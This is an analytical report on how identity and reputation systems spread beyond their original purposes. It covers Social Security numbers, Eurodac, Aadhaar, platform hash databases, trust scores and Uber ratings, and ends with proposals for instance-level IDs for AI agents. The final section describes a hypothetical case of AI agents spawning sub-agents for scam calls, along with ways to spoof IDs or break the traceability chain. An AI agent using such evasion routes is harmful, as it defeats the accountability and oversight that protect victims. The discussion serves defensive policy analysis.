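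The Social Security number was a poor choice for a secret. Until the 1970s, the government issued most numbers without requiring proof of identity. In 1938, a wallet manufacturer in Lockport, New York, put sample cards in its wallets that showed the real number of an executive's secretary. Thousands of buyers used the number as their own, and 5,755 people were using it in 1943. By 2004, about 42 million Medicare cards displayed the holder's full number, and 41 states had numbers in public records, most often in court and property files.

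The Commission's survey found that thieves opened new accounts in the names of 1.8 million people in 2005 and misused the existing accounts of another 6.5 million. It is unclear how many of these thefts depended on a Social Security number, because victims often don't know how the thief got their details. But the Commission reported general agreement that the number makes identity theft easier. It also noted that businesses may have too little reason to improve their checks, since victims bear part of the cost.

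The case for using the Social Security number as an identifier is stronger. Businesses told the Commission that nothing else matched records as cheaply and accurately, because the number is unique, permanent and common to all organisations. These firms would have had to pay for a replacement, but the Commission found broad agreement that the use was often beneficial. It therefore focused on persuading businesses to stop accepting the number as proof of identity, and doubted that anyone could make it secret again. An AI agent's identifier would have the same weakness if shops took it as proof of who had sent the agent, which the signed credential is meant to prove separately.

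#### Social Security records and voter rolls

In 2025 Social Security records gained another use, checking voter rolls for noncitizens. The Department of Homeland Security runs SAVE, a federal system about 40 years old for checking the immigration status of noncitizens who apply for public benefits. According to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026), the department linked SAVE to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and encouraged states to upload their entire voter rolls.

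DHS and Social Security notified the public months after they agreed to share data. They signed the agreement on May 15, 2025, but did not release it until September, according to the Fair Elections Center (2025), a voting rights group. On October 31, DHS (2025) published a notice updating SAVE's stated purpose. Social Security published its own notice for public comment on November 12, about six months after the agreement. The privacy group EPIC points out that when the agencies made the agreement, Social Security's existing notice did not list this kind of sharing among the permitted uses.

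In June 2026 a federal judge blocked the expanded system, finding that it violated the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act. On September 25 the Supreme Court let the government use it again for now, over three dissents. The majority reasoned that the judge's order also prevented checks on individual voters, which federal law allows in the 90 days before an election. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson replied that nothing authorised the modified system or overrode the confidentiality rules.

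The government defends SAVE on the grounds that it finds people who are not entitled to vote. By the government's count, SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, or about one in 2,300. A flag is weak proof that someone is a noncitizen. Texas flagged 2,724 people, and counties later confirmed that at least 578 (21 percent) were citizens, according to Knutson (2026) in *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges*. Knutson writes for an outlet that opposes the programme, but he takes his figures from Texas officials. The figures don't establish how many of the others were noncitizens, or whether any of them had voted.

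### Eurodac

Under the EU's Dublin rules, one member state is responsible for each asylum claim, often the state where the person first entered. Eurodac, a central fingerprint database that began operating in January 2003, helps officials identify that state. If a man applies for asylum in Germany and his fingerprints match a set that Greece took earlier, Greece may have to take him back.

As well as asylum seekers, the original regulation already covered people caught crossing the border irregularly and people found living in the EU without permission. *The Impact of EURODAC in EU Migration Law* (Queiroz, 2019) quotes the legal scholar Evelien Brouwer, who called this scope "unacceptably large" because these people had not applied for asylum. The objection seems weaker for those caught at the border, since the Dublin rules depend on knowing where somebody entered.

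#### Opening the database to the police

In 2007 the European Commission signalled interest in using Eurodac for law enforcement. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, objected in a 2012 statement headed "Erosion of fundamental rights creeps along" that the Commission had not adequately explained why the police should single out asylum seekers. The EU adopted the change anyway in June 2013, and it applied from July 2015.

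The 2013 regulation included safeguards. It banned systematic searches of Eurodac and required investigators to search their own country's fingerprint files and those of other member states first. A separate verifying authority then had to check that the request concerned terrorism or another serious crime in a specific case, and that there were reasonable grounds to think a comparison would help.

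The argument for police access rests on possible cases, such as fingerprints from a murder scene that might belong to someone whose only record in Europe is an asylum application. The Supervisor complained that the Commission had not shown the need for access. The burden falls on people who are not suspected of anything. Police can search a refugee's prints because she asked for protection, while a citizen with no criminal record usually has no prints on file. Queiroz argues that this associates asylum seekers with criminals.

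#### A general migration database

After about a million asylum seekers arrived in 2015, the Commission proposed expanding Eurodac again, and the EU adopted the expansion in May 2024. The full title of *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024) now includes identifying "illegally staying third-country nationals and stateless persons" among Eurodac's tasks. According to Peers (2024), a law professor at Royal Holloway, University of London, the additions also include general support for the asylum system and help with resettling refugees. He expected the regulation to apply from spring 2026, with special rules for people under temporary protection, such as those who fled Ukraine.

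| | 2000 regulation | 2013 regulation | 2024 regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Deciding which state handles an asylum claim | The same, plus police searches | Asylum and resettlement generally, identifying people without a right to stay, police searches |
| Biometric data | Fingerprints | Fingerprints | Fingerprints and facial images |
| Minimum age | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| Storage for asylum applicants | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
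| Storage for irregular border crossers | 2 years | 18 months | 5 years |
| Storage for people found without a right to stay | None, comparison only | None, comparison only | 5 years |

*Resistance is useless*, an online analysis of the Eurodac regulations, notes that the 2013 version shortened the storage period for data on irregular border crossers. But the same version also removed a block that had hidden the data of recognised refugees.

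Under the 2024 regulation, verifying authorities can still reject a bad police search request, but they don't control how many people are in the database. A lawful police search can now include the fingerprints of a six-year-old, which Eurodac would not have held under the old rules. Another article of the regulation connects Eurodac to ETIAS, the EU's system for screening visa-free travellers before they arrive.

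Purpose limitation offered little protection here, because the EU legislature could rewrite the purpose. Queiroz calls the result an erosion of the principle. It is less clear whether this is function creep in Koops's sense, which requires the change to be imperceptible. Eurodac's proper activity certainly changed, but the EU published each proposal and enacted the changes by regulation, and critics attacked them as transformative at the time.

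### Aadhaar

Aadhaar is a 12-digit number that the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) links to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. The government introduced it in 2010, largely to ensure subsidised food, fuel and cash reached the right people and not middlemen or invented recipients. A shopkeeper scans a customer's finger, and the device sends the print and number to UIDAI, which confirms whether they match. Business Today's *UIDAI launches new face authentication software development kit to ease Aadhaar access* (2026) puts the volume at around 100 million authentications a day. UIDAI is preparing for 250 to 300 million.

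#### What the Supreme Court decided in 2018

Parliament gave the system a legal basis in the Aadhaar Act of 2016. Section 57 let companies as well as the state use Aadhaar to establish someone's identity, and banks and phone companies did so on a large scale. Opponents challenged the whole Act as a violation of privacy.

In September 2018, India's Supreme Court upheld most of the Aadhaar Act by four votes to one. The government could keep requiring Aadhaar for publicly funded subsidies and benefits and for income tax returns. But the judges struck down the rules requiring people to link their number to bank accounts and mobile phones, and the part of section 57 that let private companies demand authentication. ThePrint's *Govt amends norms to restore Aadhaar verification process for private entities* (2025) quotes the court calling the section "susceptible to misuse". According to the law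 firm King Stubb & Kasiva's *Government Amends Norms to Restore Aadhaar Verification Process for Private Entities*, only government bodies and entities operating under a specific section of the law could still use Aadhaar to authenticate people after the ruling.

#### How private companies returned

Parliament amended the Act less than a year later, in 2019, to let banks and phone companies verify customers through Aadhaar again, provided that the customer agreed and could use another document instead. This was arguably a response to the judgment rather than a way around it, since the court had objected to companies relying on contracts without a supporting law, and the old rules had made linking compulsory.

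In January 2025 the government went further by changing its rules, which did not require an Act of Parliament. A private company in any sector can now propose a use for Aadhaar authentication and start once the government approves it. Digital India's *Notification of Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance* (2025) gives the aim as more transparency and inclusivity in decision-making. The law firm Khaitan & Co's *Aadhaar authentication for private entities* offers a more concrete defence, that the existing infrastructure could make customer checks much cheaper. That is plausible, but it is a forecast. The firm also finds the approval criteria ambiguous, so it is hard to tell which proposals the government would have to refuse.

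Businesses can also verify Aadhaar offline, without using UIDAI's servers. A person shows a digitally signed record, and the business checks the signature instead of sending a fingerprint to the central database. UIDAI has signed up 300 organisations since January 2026, in sectors including hotels, healthcare, education, events and gig work, according to the Daily Pioneer's *UIDAI onboards 300 offline verification seeking entities* (2026). UIDAI defends the method as a replacement for photocopies of Aadhaar cards, which many businesses keep although the Act forbids it.

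The check is an improvement for a hotel guest who would otherwise hand over a photocopy, but because it is quick and tidy, it also gives businesses that never asked for identification a reason to start. The number of organisations signed up doesn't show how many collected photocopies before. *UIDAI plans Aadhaar reforms for Indians abroad as it broadens domestic use* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that UIDAI also plans to expand biometric authentication within India and extend Aadhaar to Indians abroad.

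#### People who lost benefits

The best evidence on exclusion concerns welfare, the use that the Supreme Court allowed. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied the introduction of fingerprint checks at ration shops in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. The shops supplied subsidised food to about 15 million people. The economists randomised which of 132 subdistricts got the checks first and compared households there with households elsewhere. Because the order was random, any consistent difference between the two groups was probably due to the checks.

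The checks alone did not reduce leakage, the food that the government pays for but beneficiaries never receive. They made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average household. Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received 10 percent less than similar households not subject to the checks. This loss reflects the whole requirement, including missing paperwork, so it does not measure how often fingerprint readers fail.

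The state then began using the transaction records to calculate how much grain each shop should still have, and reduced deliveries to match. Leakage fell substantially, but beneficiaries also received less. The economists did not randomise this change, so its effects are less certain. The results suggest that the fraud savings came from how the state used the records, and that part of the savings was grain that genuine recipients would otherwise have received.

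Some people cannot pass a fingerprint check because their fingerprints are missing or unreadable by machine. Queiroz puts them at roughly 5 percent of the world's population, especially children and the elderly. An elderly widow with worn fingertips may have a valid Aadhaar number and a ration card and still be refused rice, unless the shop has another way to identify her.

The government has nevertheless extended the requirement to subsidised cooking gas, and since October 1, 2026, households have needed biometric authentication to get subsidised refills. Burt (2026), in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India's digital ID mandatory*, regards this as the end of Aadhaar's voluntary status in practice. Two weeks later, the Ministry of Social Justice issued rules on identity checks for welfare schemes. According to a headline in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026),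 government benefits will not stop for people without Aadhaar. How much this helps will depend on whether local offices accept other documents when a scan fails.

### Informal adoption, open legislation and a reversed court limit

Informal adoption was the hardest of the three routes to oppose. When universities started using the Social Security number for student records, opponents had no bill to vote against and no official to petition. By the time Congress passed a general rule, so many agencies depended on the number that the rule had to exempt them. Some of the expansion was formal, though. Later statutes made many of the uses compulsory, and the 2025 link to voter rolls came from a formal agreement that the public could not read for months.

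Eurodac's critics had much more opportunity to influence the law. They could read the proposals, object before the vote and obtain conditions on police searches, but they did not get a smaller database. Legislating openly also made the new uses harder to challenge afterwards, because police searches now fall within Eurodac's stated purpose.

The Indian judgment was the strongest limit of the three, since it took away a use that companies already had. But the court left the database and its scanners in place, and the companies still wanted a cheap way to check their customers. Banks and phone companies had a legal way to use Aadhaar again within a year, and other businesses had one within seven. The court also let the government require Aadhaar for benefits, so the judgment did not protect the Jharkhand families whose rations shrank.

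## Platform moderation: hash databases, user trust scores and driver ratings

Legislatures and courts set many of the limits on credit reports and identity databases. But when an online platform removes a video or a driver, the company has usually written the rule, and it also applies the rule and hears the appeal. Hash databases let companies block copies of known files, trust scores help them decide whose complaints to believe, and customer ratings affect which drivers can keep working. The evidence that these systems have spread beyond their original uses is good for hash databases, mixed for ratings and almost absent for trust scores.

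### Hash databases

In December 2009 Microsoft announced PhotoDNA, a program that recognises known photographs of child sexual abuse. Microsoft (2009) credited its research division and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College. The program converts a photograph to greyscale, divides it into a grid and gives each square a number, and the list of numbers is the photograph's hash (Microsoft, 2015). The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American non-profit, compiles the hashes of known abuse images. When someone uploads a photograph, the platform computes its hash and compares it with that set, so it can block a copy before any employee sees it.

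A cryptographic hash identifies only exact copies, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. PhotoDNA uses a perceptual hash, which gives similar pictures similar numbers. If someone saves an image at lower quality, most squares in its grid keep nearly the same values and the program still finds the match. Someone has to choose how close the numbers must be to count as a match, and a looser setting catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures.

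*The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020) reports that Facebook adopted PhotoDNA in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016. A hash contains no information about why somebody posted a file. This hardly matters for child abuse images because, as the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, points out, publishing them is unlawful in any context. Mistakes can still spread widely. In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that keeps a similar list, added an album cover by the rock band Scorpions. Internet providers then blocked the band's Wikipedia entry, and most British users could not edit Wikipedia at all.

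#### From abuse images to terrorist material

Technology executives at first resisted a similar database for terrorist material. People disagree about what counts as terrorism, and some governments apply the word to their opponents. One executive predicted that once governments heard of such a database, "they would all come knocking". But after the attacks in Paris and Brussels, European legislators threatened to regulate companies that did not act voluntarily, and by the end of 2016 the companies had changed their minds. In a joint statement quoted in Reason (2016), they promised that each company would choose which hashes to contribute and apply its own policies to any match, and that matches would not be removed automatically.

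The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, now runs the database. At first it accepted only images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list, mainly al-Qaeda and Islamic State. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, GIFCT began to accept footage that attackers had made of their own violence. GIFCT (2021) acknowledged in a report on its rules that the gunman's manifesto still didn't qualify, nor did the tract that another attacker posted before a massacre in El Paso that year.

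GIFCT's database consisted largely of Islamist content until its next expansion, which Culliford (2021) reported would add attackers' manifestos and other publications and links, including material from the Proud Boys, the Three Percenters and neo-Nazi groups. GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) formalized the change. An entry now qualifies if it comes from a group on the UN list, if an attacker made it, or if it meets "behavioral" criteria that don't depend on any government's list.

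By the end of 2024 the database held about 2.3 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items, according to GIFCT (2025). About 91 percent of the hashes were labelled by type of behaviour. Three-quarters of these labels were for glorifying terrorist acts, 5 percent for recruitment and instruction, and 2 percent for imminent threats. Glorification is the hardest of these to define. David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, complained that the database required companies to make fine legal decisions about such terms. The hash of an execution video will also match whether an account posts the clip as propaganda or as evidence of a war crime.

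The legal scholar Danielle Citron calls this pattern "censorship creep", in which a tool built to control one kind of speech is turned on others. Koops's definition of function creep fits some of these changes better than others. The companies copied the method of the child abuse databases but built a separate database for terrorist material, so the original databases kept their function. The change within GIFCT's own database is closer to function creep, because the companies first used it to enforce a list that governments had agreed on and now also use it to enforce criteria they drew up themselves. GIFCT published each expansion, much as the EU did with Eurodac, and had a good reason for the last one, because the old rules largely missed white supremacist violence. But outsiders can read the rules and not the entries, so they cannot check whether the practice has changed more than the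 rules have.

#### Who can add an entry and who can appeal

Only member companies that have signed an information-sharing agreement can add hashes. GIFCT had 33 members at the end of 2024, and about two dozen of them were using the database or preparing to. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) lists Anthropic, TikTok and Roblox among the companies that joined that year, and GIFCT (2026) counted 44 members in November. Representatives of member companies make up its Operating Board, which Meta chairs. An independent committee advises the board.

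Suppose a human rights researcher posts a clip of a bombing to document a war crime. One platform removes the clip as propaganda and adds its hash to a shared database, and a second platform matches the hash and removes her copy there. She can appeal to both, because companies that use the database must have an adequate appeals process, as GIFCT's director Nick Rasmussen noted in *HRIA Response Letter* (2021). But if the second platform restores her clip, the hash stays in the database until the first platform withdraws it. She may never learn that a shared hash led to the removal. Douek found that nobody outside the membership could see what the database contained or who had added an item, and that no independent body existed to audit or challenge the entries.

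Members can mark whether they agree or disagree with one another's entries. By the end of 2024, about 2 percent of hashes had any feedback, nearly all of it agreement. This might mean that the entries are accurate or that members rarely check them. GIFCT seems worried about the second possibility, since it is studying what stops members from giving feedback.

GIFCT still says that a match does not trigger automatic removal, as the companies promised in 2016. Each company can decide for itself whether to remove matched content, but small platforms have few staff to check matches. Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), a summary of a discussion among companies and rights groups, says that such systems often leave little room for human review and that users may get no explanation or recourse.

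Companies and governments are known to mislabel other material as terrorist content. YouTube has deleted more than 100,000 videos from the Syrian Archive, a group that preserves evidence of abuses in Syria. In April 2019 a French police unit told the Internet Archive to take down more than 500 URLs as terrorist propaganda, including a collection of Grateful Dead recordings and Project Gutenberg's page of public domain books. Neither case is known to have involved the shared database, so they don't show how often it spreads a mistake from one platform to another, and only its members have the data to find out.

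#### From files to accounts

Companies have also begun to share more than hashes. The Global Network Initiative describes a rapid move into "signal sharing", which can include web addresses, usernames and other identifiers. These signals help companies catch activity that doesn't involve a known file, such as trafficking or large scams. Some financial firms are looking into contributing signals too.

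Platforms have gone from sharing hashes, which can block a video without affecting the person who posted it, to also sharing usernames, which can identify that person on other platforms. BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on human rights, examined the risks of such sharing in Lantern, a programme through which technology companies share signals about child exploitation. It warned that a platform might penalise users without notice for something they did elsewhere, and that they might have no effective way to appeal. Participants in the Global Network Initiative also feared "scope creep", in which companies gradually use a signal for purposes with less justification than the original one. Both concerns are predictions rather than documented cases.

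### Facebook's trust score

In August 2018 Facebook disclosed that it had been rating its users with a score between zero and one that predicted their trustworthiness. It had asked people to report false news, but some reported accurate stories because they disliked the argument or wanted to hurt a particular publisher. The company developed the score over the previous year in response, according to a Washington Post story reprinted by the South China Morning Post as *Facebook is rating the trustworthiness of its users to fight fake news*.

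The Week's *Facebook is rating your trustworthiness* explains that Facebook checked users' reports with a third party and looked for people who repeatedly made false ones. If somebody reports ten articles as false and nine turn out to be accurate, it makes sense to give the eleventh report less weight. This narrow use is sensible because a company that believed every report would let organised groups decide which newspapers to suppress.

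Facebook disclosed little else. Tessa Lyons, the product manager in charge of fighting misinformation, said that the score was one signal among thousands and that no user had a single unified reputation score. The Next Web's *Facebook implements trust scoring for all users* (2018) reported that the only criterion she would confirm was a person's history of reports. The Columbia Journalism Review said the score also covered what people posted, which would make it a much broader judgment. Netimperative's *Facebook gives every user a secret reputation score to tackle fake news* (2018) reported that only the misinformation team used the score at the time. Users had no apparent way to find out their own scores.

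Facebook kept the criteria secret so that people could not game them. The concern is reasonable, because a group that knew the formula could report a few obvious hoaxes to raise its scores and then falsely report an honest publisher. But secrecy also prevents users from correcting a score based on an error, whereas Americans have had the right to correct errors in their credit files since 1970.

It is unknown whether Facebook still calculates user trust scores, or whether a low score ever affected anything besides the weight of a user's reports, such as how widely Facebook showed the user's own posts. The case is therefore weak evidence of function creep, though people sometimes cite it as a step towards general reputation scoring. Users would have had no way to notice if another team at Facebook had started to use the scores.

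### Driver ratings

After a trip, Uber passengers can rate their driver from one to five stars. The average helps the next passenger judge the driver. According to Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026), the company also compares the average with a minimum for the driver's city, and drivers who fall below it can lose access to some or all of the platform. Customers who think they are rating one trip are also helping to decide whether the driver can work.

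It is hard to say whether using ratings to remove drivers was ever a new use. The Points Guy cites documents leaked in 2015 that set 4.6 as the rating at which Uber would consider removing a driver, and by 2019 the company said that drivers had "long" had to meet a minimum. The change for passengers is well documented. They had been rated for years with almost no risk of removal, but in May 2019 Uber announced that riders in the United States and Canada could lose their accounts if their rating fell significantly below their city's average, as World Economic Forum's *Uber will start deactivating riders with low ratings* (2019) reports. Uber presented this as fairness to drivers, saying that accountability should be "a two-way street". It was open about the change, but riders could now lose access to the service because of ratings they had earned when little depended on them.

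#### How a few bad ratings remove a driver

Uber drivers in Minneapolis and St Paul needed an average rating of at least 4.5 in 2023. *Driver Access to the Platform* (2023), Uber's presentation for Minnesota officials, calls this the lowest threshold in the country. Uber averages a driver's last 500 ratings, so each new rating replaces the oldest one. Suppose a driver has 440 five-star ratings and 60 one-star ratings, for an average of 4.52. If each new one-star rating replaces a five-star one, three of them lower the average to just under 4.5.

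| | Five-star ratings | One-star ratings | Total stars | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 440 | 60 | 2,260 | 4.520 |
| After one bad trip | 439 | 61 | 2,256 | 4.512 |
| After two | 438 | 62 | 2,252 | 4.504 |
| After three | 437 | 63 | 2,248 | 4.496 |

Three unhappy passengers are enough to move this driver below the threshold, although more than 87 percent of the last 500 gave the highest rating. Each rating changes the average more when there are fewer trips. A driver with 20 ratings, 17 of five stars and three of one star, would average 4.4.

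Uber warns drivers by email and text message as their average nears the minimum, and suspends their account if it falls below. Drivers who complete a "quality improvement course" can return and have several trips to raise their average. If it keeps falling below the minimum, Uber permanently closes the account to passenger trips. These steps protect drivers from a single bad evening, but several trips can do little to change an average of 500 ratings. If the driver in the example earned five stars on every trip after returning, the average would reach 4.5 again only when one of the old one-star ratings dropped out of the count.

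#### Bias and rating inflation

Passengers don't have to explain their ratings, so prejudice can affect a driver's average without being noticed. Uber accepts that this is a problem, and in August 2023 it began a new effort to exclude one- and two-star ratings from abusive riders, along with ratings that came with complaints about matters such as price, traffic or a bad map. Its 2026 policy also mentions excluding ratings from "overly negative or biased riders".

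Neither document says how many ratings Uber excludes or whether some groups of drivers still score lower than others for the same service. The exclusions probably work best against passengers who give everyone bad ratings or write an irrelevant complaint. A passenger who gives most drivers five stars but gives four to those with a foreign accent would be much harder to detect. If a fifth of passengers did this, an affected driver's average would fall by 0.2 without any one-star ratings, for example from 4.65 to 4.45.

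The cut-off also makes a four-star rating count against a driver, even though it sounds like praise. A driver who got four stars from slightly more than half of the passengers and five from the rest would fall below 4.5. Passengers who know this, and don't want a driver to lose their job over an ordinary trip, have a reason to give five stars every time. Economists call the general upward drift of scores rating inflation. As ratings cluster near the top, the average becomes less useful to the next passenger, and the few people who still give low ratings have more influence over who is removed.

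A minimum rating of 4.5 or 4.6 suggests that most trips receive five stars, since Uber could otherwise keep few drivers. It doesn't show how much of this is due to inflation rather than good service. Inflation may also reinforce itself. According to The Points Guy, Uber considers the average scores of a city's drivers when it sets the minimum there. If other drivers' ratings rise, the minimum could rise too, and a driver could fall below it without driving any worse. Ratings of AI agents could develop the same way if shops refused every agent below a fixed average.

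#### Appeals

Uber drivers in Colorado can appeal within 30 days of losing access, and Uber must normally answer within 14 days. Drivers can submit documents, recordings and dashcam footage. State law makes Uber's policy enforceable as part of the driver's contract, but Uber still decides the appeal.

Figures on how drivers' appeals turn out are scarce. In 2023 Uber worked with Somali Community Resettlement Services, a Minnesota non-profit that helped drivers contest their removal. The group had a direct line to Uber's review team and submitted 51 cases, of which about 12 percent, or roughly six, ended with the driver back on the platform. The cases were not limited to low ratings, and the non-profit's clients may not have been typical. The low success rate could mean that most of the removals were justified or that Uber was reluctant to reverse its own decisions.

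Uber reverses a decision to remove a driver if it finds an error, evidence that a customer abused the complaints system, or new and relevant information. A driver accused of hitting a passenger may have a video that disproves it. A low average rating is much harder to disprove, because it combines the opinions of passengers from many trips.

Some places have given outsiders a role in drivers' appeals. Under a 2016 agreement in New York City, the Independent Drivers Guild can represent licensed drivers, and the American Arbitration Association runs the hearings. A 2022 Washington State law requires companies to give written reasons and agree an appeals process with a drivers' centre that can represent the driver. Regulators and unions can therefore limit a company's control over appeals, even where the company still sets the threshold.

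### The platforms' defence

Platforms reply that no human staff could do this work unaided, and for child abuse images they are clearly right. The Internet Watch Foundation added 317,101 images and videos to its hash list in 2025. Counter Extremism Project's *Child Abusers Run Rampant as Tech Companies Look the Other Way* quotes a New York Times investigation, which found that almost none of the abuse images detected in one year would have been discovered without systems like PhotoDNA. Hashing also spares employees from viewing the same photograph each time somebody uploads it.

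Sharing the tools stops people from simply moving to another platform. When Telegram removed Islamic State accounts, their users went to an app called Riot, and when Riot removed them they went to TamTam, a smaller service with less capacity to respond. Small companies can't build defences on the scale of YouTube's, which spent more than $100 million on technology to detect copyright violations. The man in Poland who ran JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site that became popular with Islamic State's supporters, struggled to moderate posts in Arabic. Without help he might have had to remove everything in that language. Douek, who is otherwise critical of these arrangements, points out that joining GIFCT gave him a less drastic option. One participant in the Global Network Initiative's discussion thought that refusing to use such tools probably carried larger human rights risks than using them.

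This is a good argument for matching files automatically, but a weaker one for letting the same companies hear every appeal. Checking a disputed entry takes far less work than checking every upload, and an outside auditor could examine a sample of the 408,000 items without slowing down the matching. Auditors would need access to the original material, which some companies delete after a fixed period, so GIFCT would have to arrange that access in advance.

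The argument from scale is even weaker for ratings. Uber says no one loses an account over a safety report without human review, and that people take part in the "vast majority" of decisions about access. In 2019, it said it expected to remove only a small number of riders because of their ratings. If removals are that rare, a person could review each one, including the trips behind the low scores, with little work. An automatic cut-off takes less work and treats people with the same average the same way, but Uber already makes exceptions for ratings it considers unfair.

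Companies can also say that a person they remove is free to go to a competitor, though how true this is depends on what they share. Uber and other companies use HireRight, a background-check firm, to exchange the names of drivers they removed for the most serious safety incidents, such as sexual assault. The case for sharing these names is strong, because a driver who attacked a passenger could otherwise sign up with another app the next day. Uber's policy doesn't list low ratings among the reasons for sharing, so a driver in Minneapolis who loses an account at 4.49 can still apply to a rival.

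## The proposal for instance-level IDs for AI systems

An AI agent that one shop blocks can go to another. To help the next shop recognise it, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed that each instance carry an ID. The agent would show this ID to the services and people it deals with, so that they could look up what it is and report what it did. Later proposals have taken up the idea, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a government-backed review of research, found it too early to tell whether such schemes would work at scale. Claims about their benefits and harms are therefore mostly predictions.

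### What an ID would contain

Chan and colleagues compare an AI ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and lets an airline or regulator find that plane's maintenance and incident history. Agents have no equivalent. A hotel-booking service can tell from an API key which customer's account is calling, but other services can't identify the account from that key. An agent can also state the name of its model, but so can an attacker's agent.

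The ID belongs to the instance because two copies of the same model can behave very differently. Their users may have given them different instructions, or an attacker may have hijacked one of them. With instance IDs, a shop could block only the hijacked copy.

An ID has two parts, an identifier and a set of attributes. In the simplest version, the identifier joins a string shared by all instances of a system to a string unique to one instance. An attribute is any information that might help someone decide how to deal with the agent. Chan and colleagues suggest that operators start with three attributes:

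- a system card, which is a document describing a system's abilities, tests and risks
- a database of incidents involving the system
- links to the agent's ancestors and descendants, meaning the instances that created it and those it created

This list is modest, but the definition of an ID doesn't limit what people may put in one. The paper also mentions the agent's memory, its standing instructions and the identity of its user. Even a single attribute, such as incidents, can have very different effects depending on how it is recorded.

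| Incidents recorded for | What a shop would see | Who is affected by a bad record |
|---|---|---|
| The system | Incidents involving any instance of it | Everyone whose agent runs on it |
| The instance | Incidents in this session | The user, until they start a new session |
| The user | Incidents involving any of the user's agents | The user, wherever they send an agent |

The information in the last row comes close to a credit file. Chan and colleagues propose starting with the first row, and think the second may become appropriate once agents run for longer. They would attach a user's identity only in high-stakes cases, such as when a company's AI system interacts with critical infrastructure.

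It isn't always obvious what counts as one instance. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to work on a computer network, which might count as one agent or seventeen. Chan and colleagues would give each copy its own ID with a link to the original, so an investigator could treat the copies as one agent or as separate agents. They would also issue a new ID when a user regenerates an answer, since the conversation can then continue along two separate branches. A saved session would keep its ID when the user reopens it. These rules work only if the operator follows them. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone who has a model's weights can run many copies at once, and that nobody can enforce one ID per instance without tying the ID to hardware.

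### Who may see an ID, and how to check it

The user, the services an agent contacts and other agents would receive the ID directly. Auditors and regulators might get it later from records. The operator could show each of them different attributes, so that a shop sees a safety certificate while only a government authority sees the user's name. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this control is limited. Anyone who learns the user's name can pass it on, and a data breach or legal investigation can expose the records to people the operator never meant to share them with.

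A shop that receives an ID also has to know that it is genuine. The paper describes three ways to cheat:

- **Tampering.** An attacker changes the ID on its way to the shop, for example to remove an incident. The encryption that already protects most web traffic prevents this.
- **ID spoofing.** An attacker invents an ID and claims that a well-known operator issued it. Operators can prevent this by signing their IDs digitally, with a trusted third party confirming whose signature it is.
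- **Instance spoofing.** An attacker copies a genuine ID and uses it for a different agent. The signature is still valid, so the shop needs proof that this ID belongs to this particular message or file.

In instance spoofing, an AI instance presents another instance's ID, much as a caller might recite somebody else's Social Security number. If shops trusted IDs without checking for spoofing, they could blame an innocent user for a stranger's fraud. Chan and colleagues therefore say that an ID should probably never be the only evidence in an investigation.

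An ID that passes all these checks can still be wrong. By April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card. A shop that followed a link to the card would have found an authentic document about an older version.

### Tracing a scam call

The clearest case for linking IDs is a hypothetical telephone scam, which would unfold as follows:

1. A user tells an agent to make scam calls.
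2. The agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps with different operators, and each of them calls different victims. Every sub-agent has an ID that names its operator and links to the first agent.
3. Each sub-agent shows its ID to the telephone company, which stores the ID in its record of the call.
4. Some of the victims complain. The telephone company informs the police, who look up the records of those calls.
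5. The police contact the operators of the sub-agents, if necessary with a warrant for their logs, and find that the IDs all lead back to the same ancestor.
6. The police and the ancestor's operator identify the user, presumably from the operator's account records.

The links combine a handful of separate complaints into one case. The design also protects privacy to some extent, because the telephone company never has to learn the user's name. But the same records would let a government find out whose agent had been calling a newspaper.

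Chan and colleagues claim only that IDs might save time in this case, since the police could already ask internet providers to trace the sub-agents' IP addresses. A scammer could also avoid IDs by choosing an operator that doesn't issue them or by running the agents at home. The telephone company could respond by refusing to connect any agent without an ID. This gating would apply equally to an agent calling a restaurant to book a table.

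Even then, the scammer could break the chain by copying the first agent's conversation into a new session by hand. To catch this, an operator would have to look for similarities between what a user typed in different sessions. Chan and colleagues consider such measures more invasive and perhaps appropriate only in high-stakes areas. Because an operator doesn't know in advance which users are scammers, it would have to compare the sessions of many people who had done nothing wrong.

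### Attaching an ID to a file

An agent that contacts a service can send its ID with the request. But pictures and documents get passed on, so the ID has to travel with the file. For this, Chan and colleagues suggest using C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. The standard was designed to show where a picture or video came from.

The C2PA standard attaches a signed record, called a manifest or Content Credential, to a file (C2PA, 2025). The record contains assertions, such as that a certain program created the image. A "claim" connects the assertions to whoever signs them, and a digital signature reveals any later change. One required assertion ties the record to the file, typically with a cryptographic hash, so editing the image makes the record invalid. Software that reads the record checks the signer's certificate against a list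 of trusted issuers. The record can also list what went into the file, including an earlier version of the image or the prompt a user gave an AI system.

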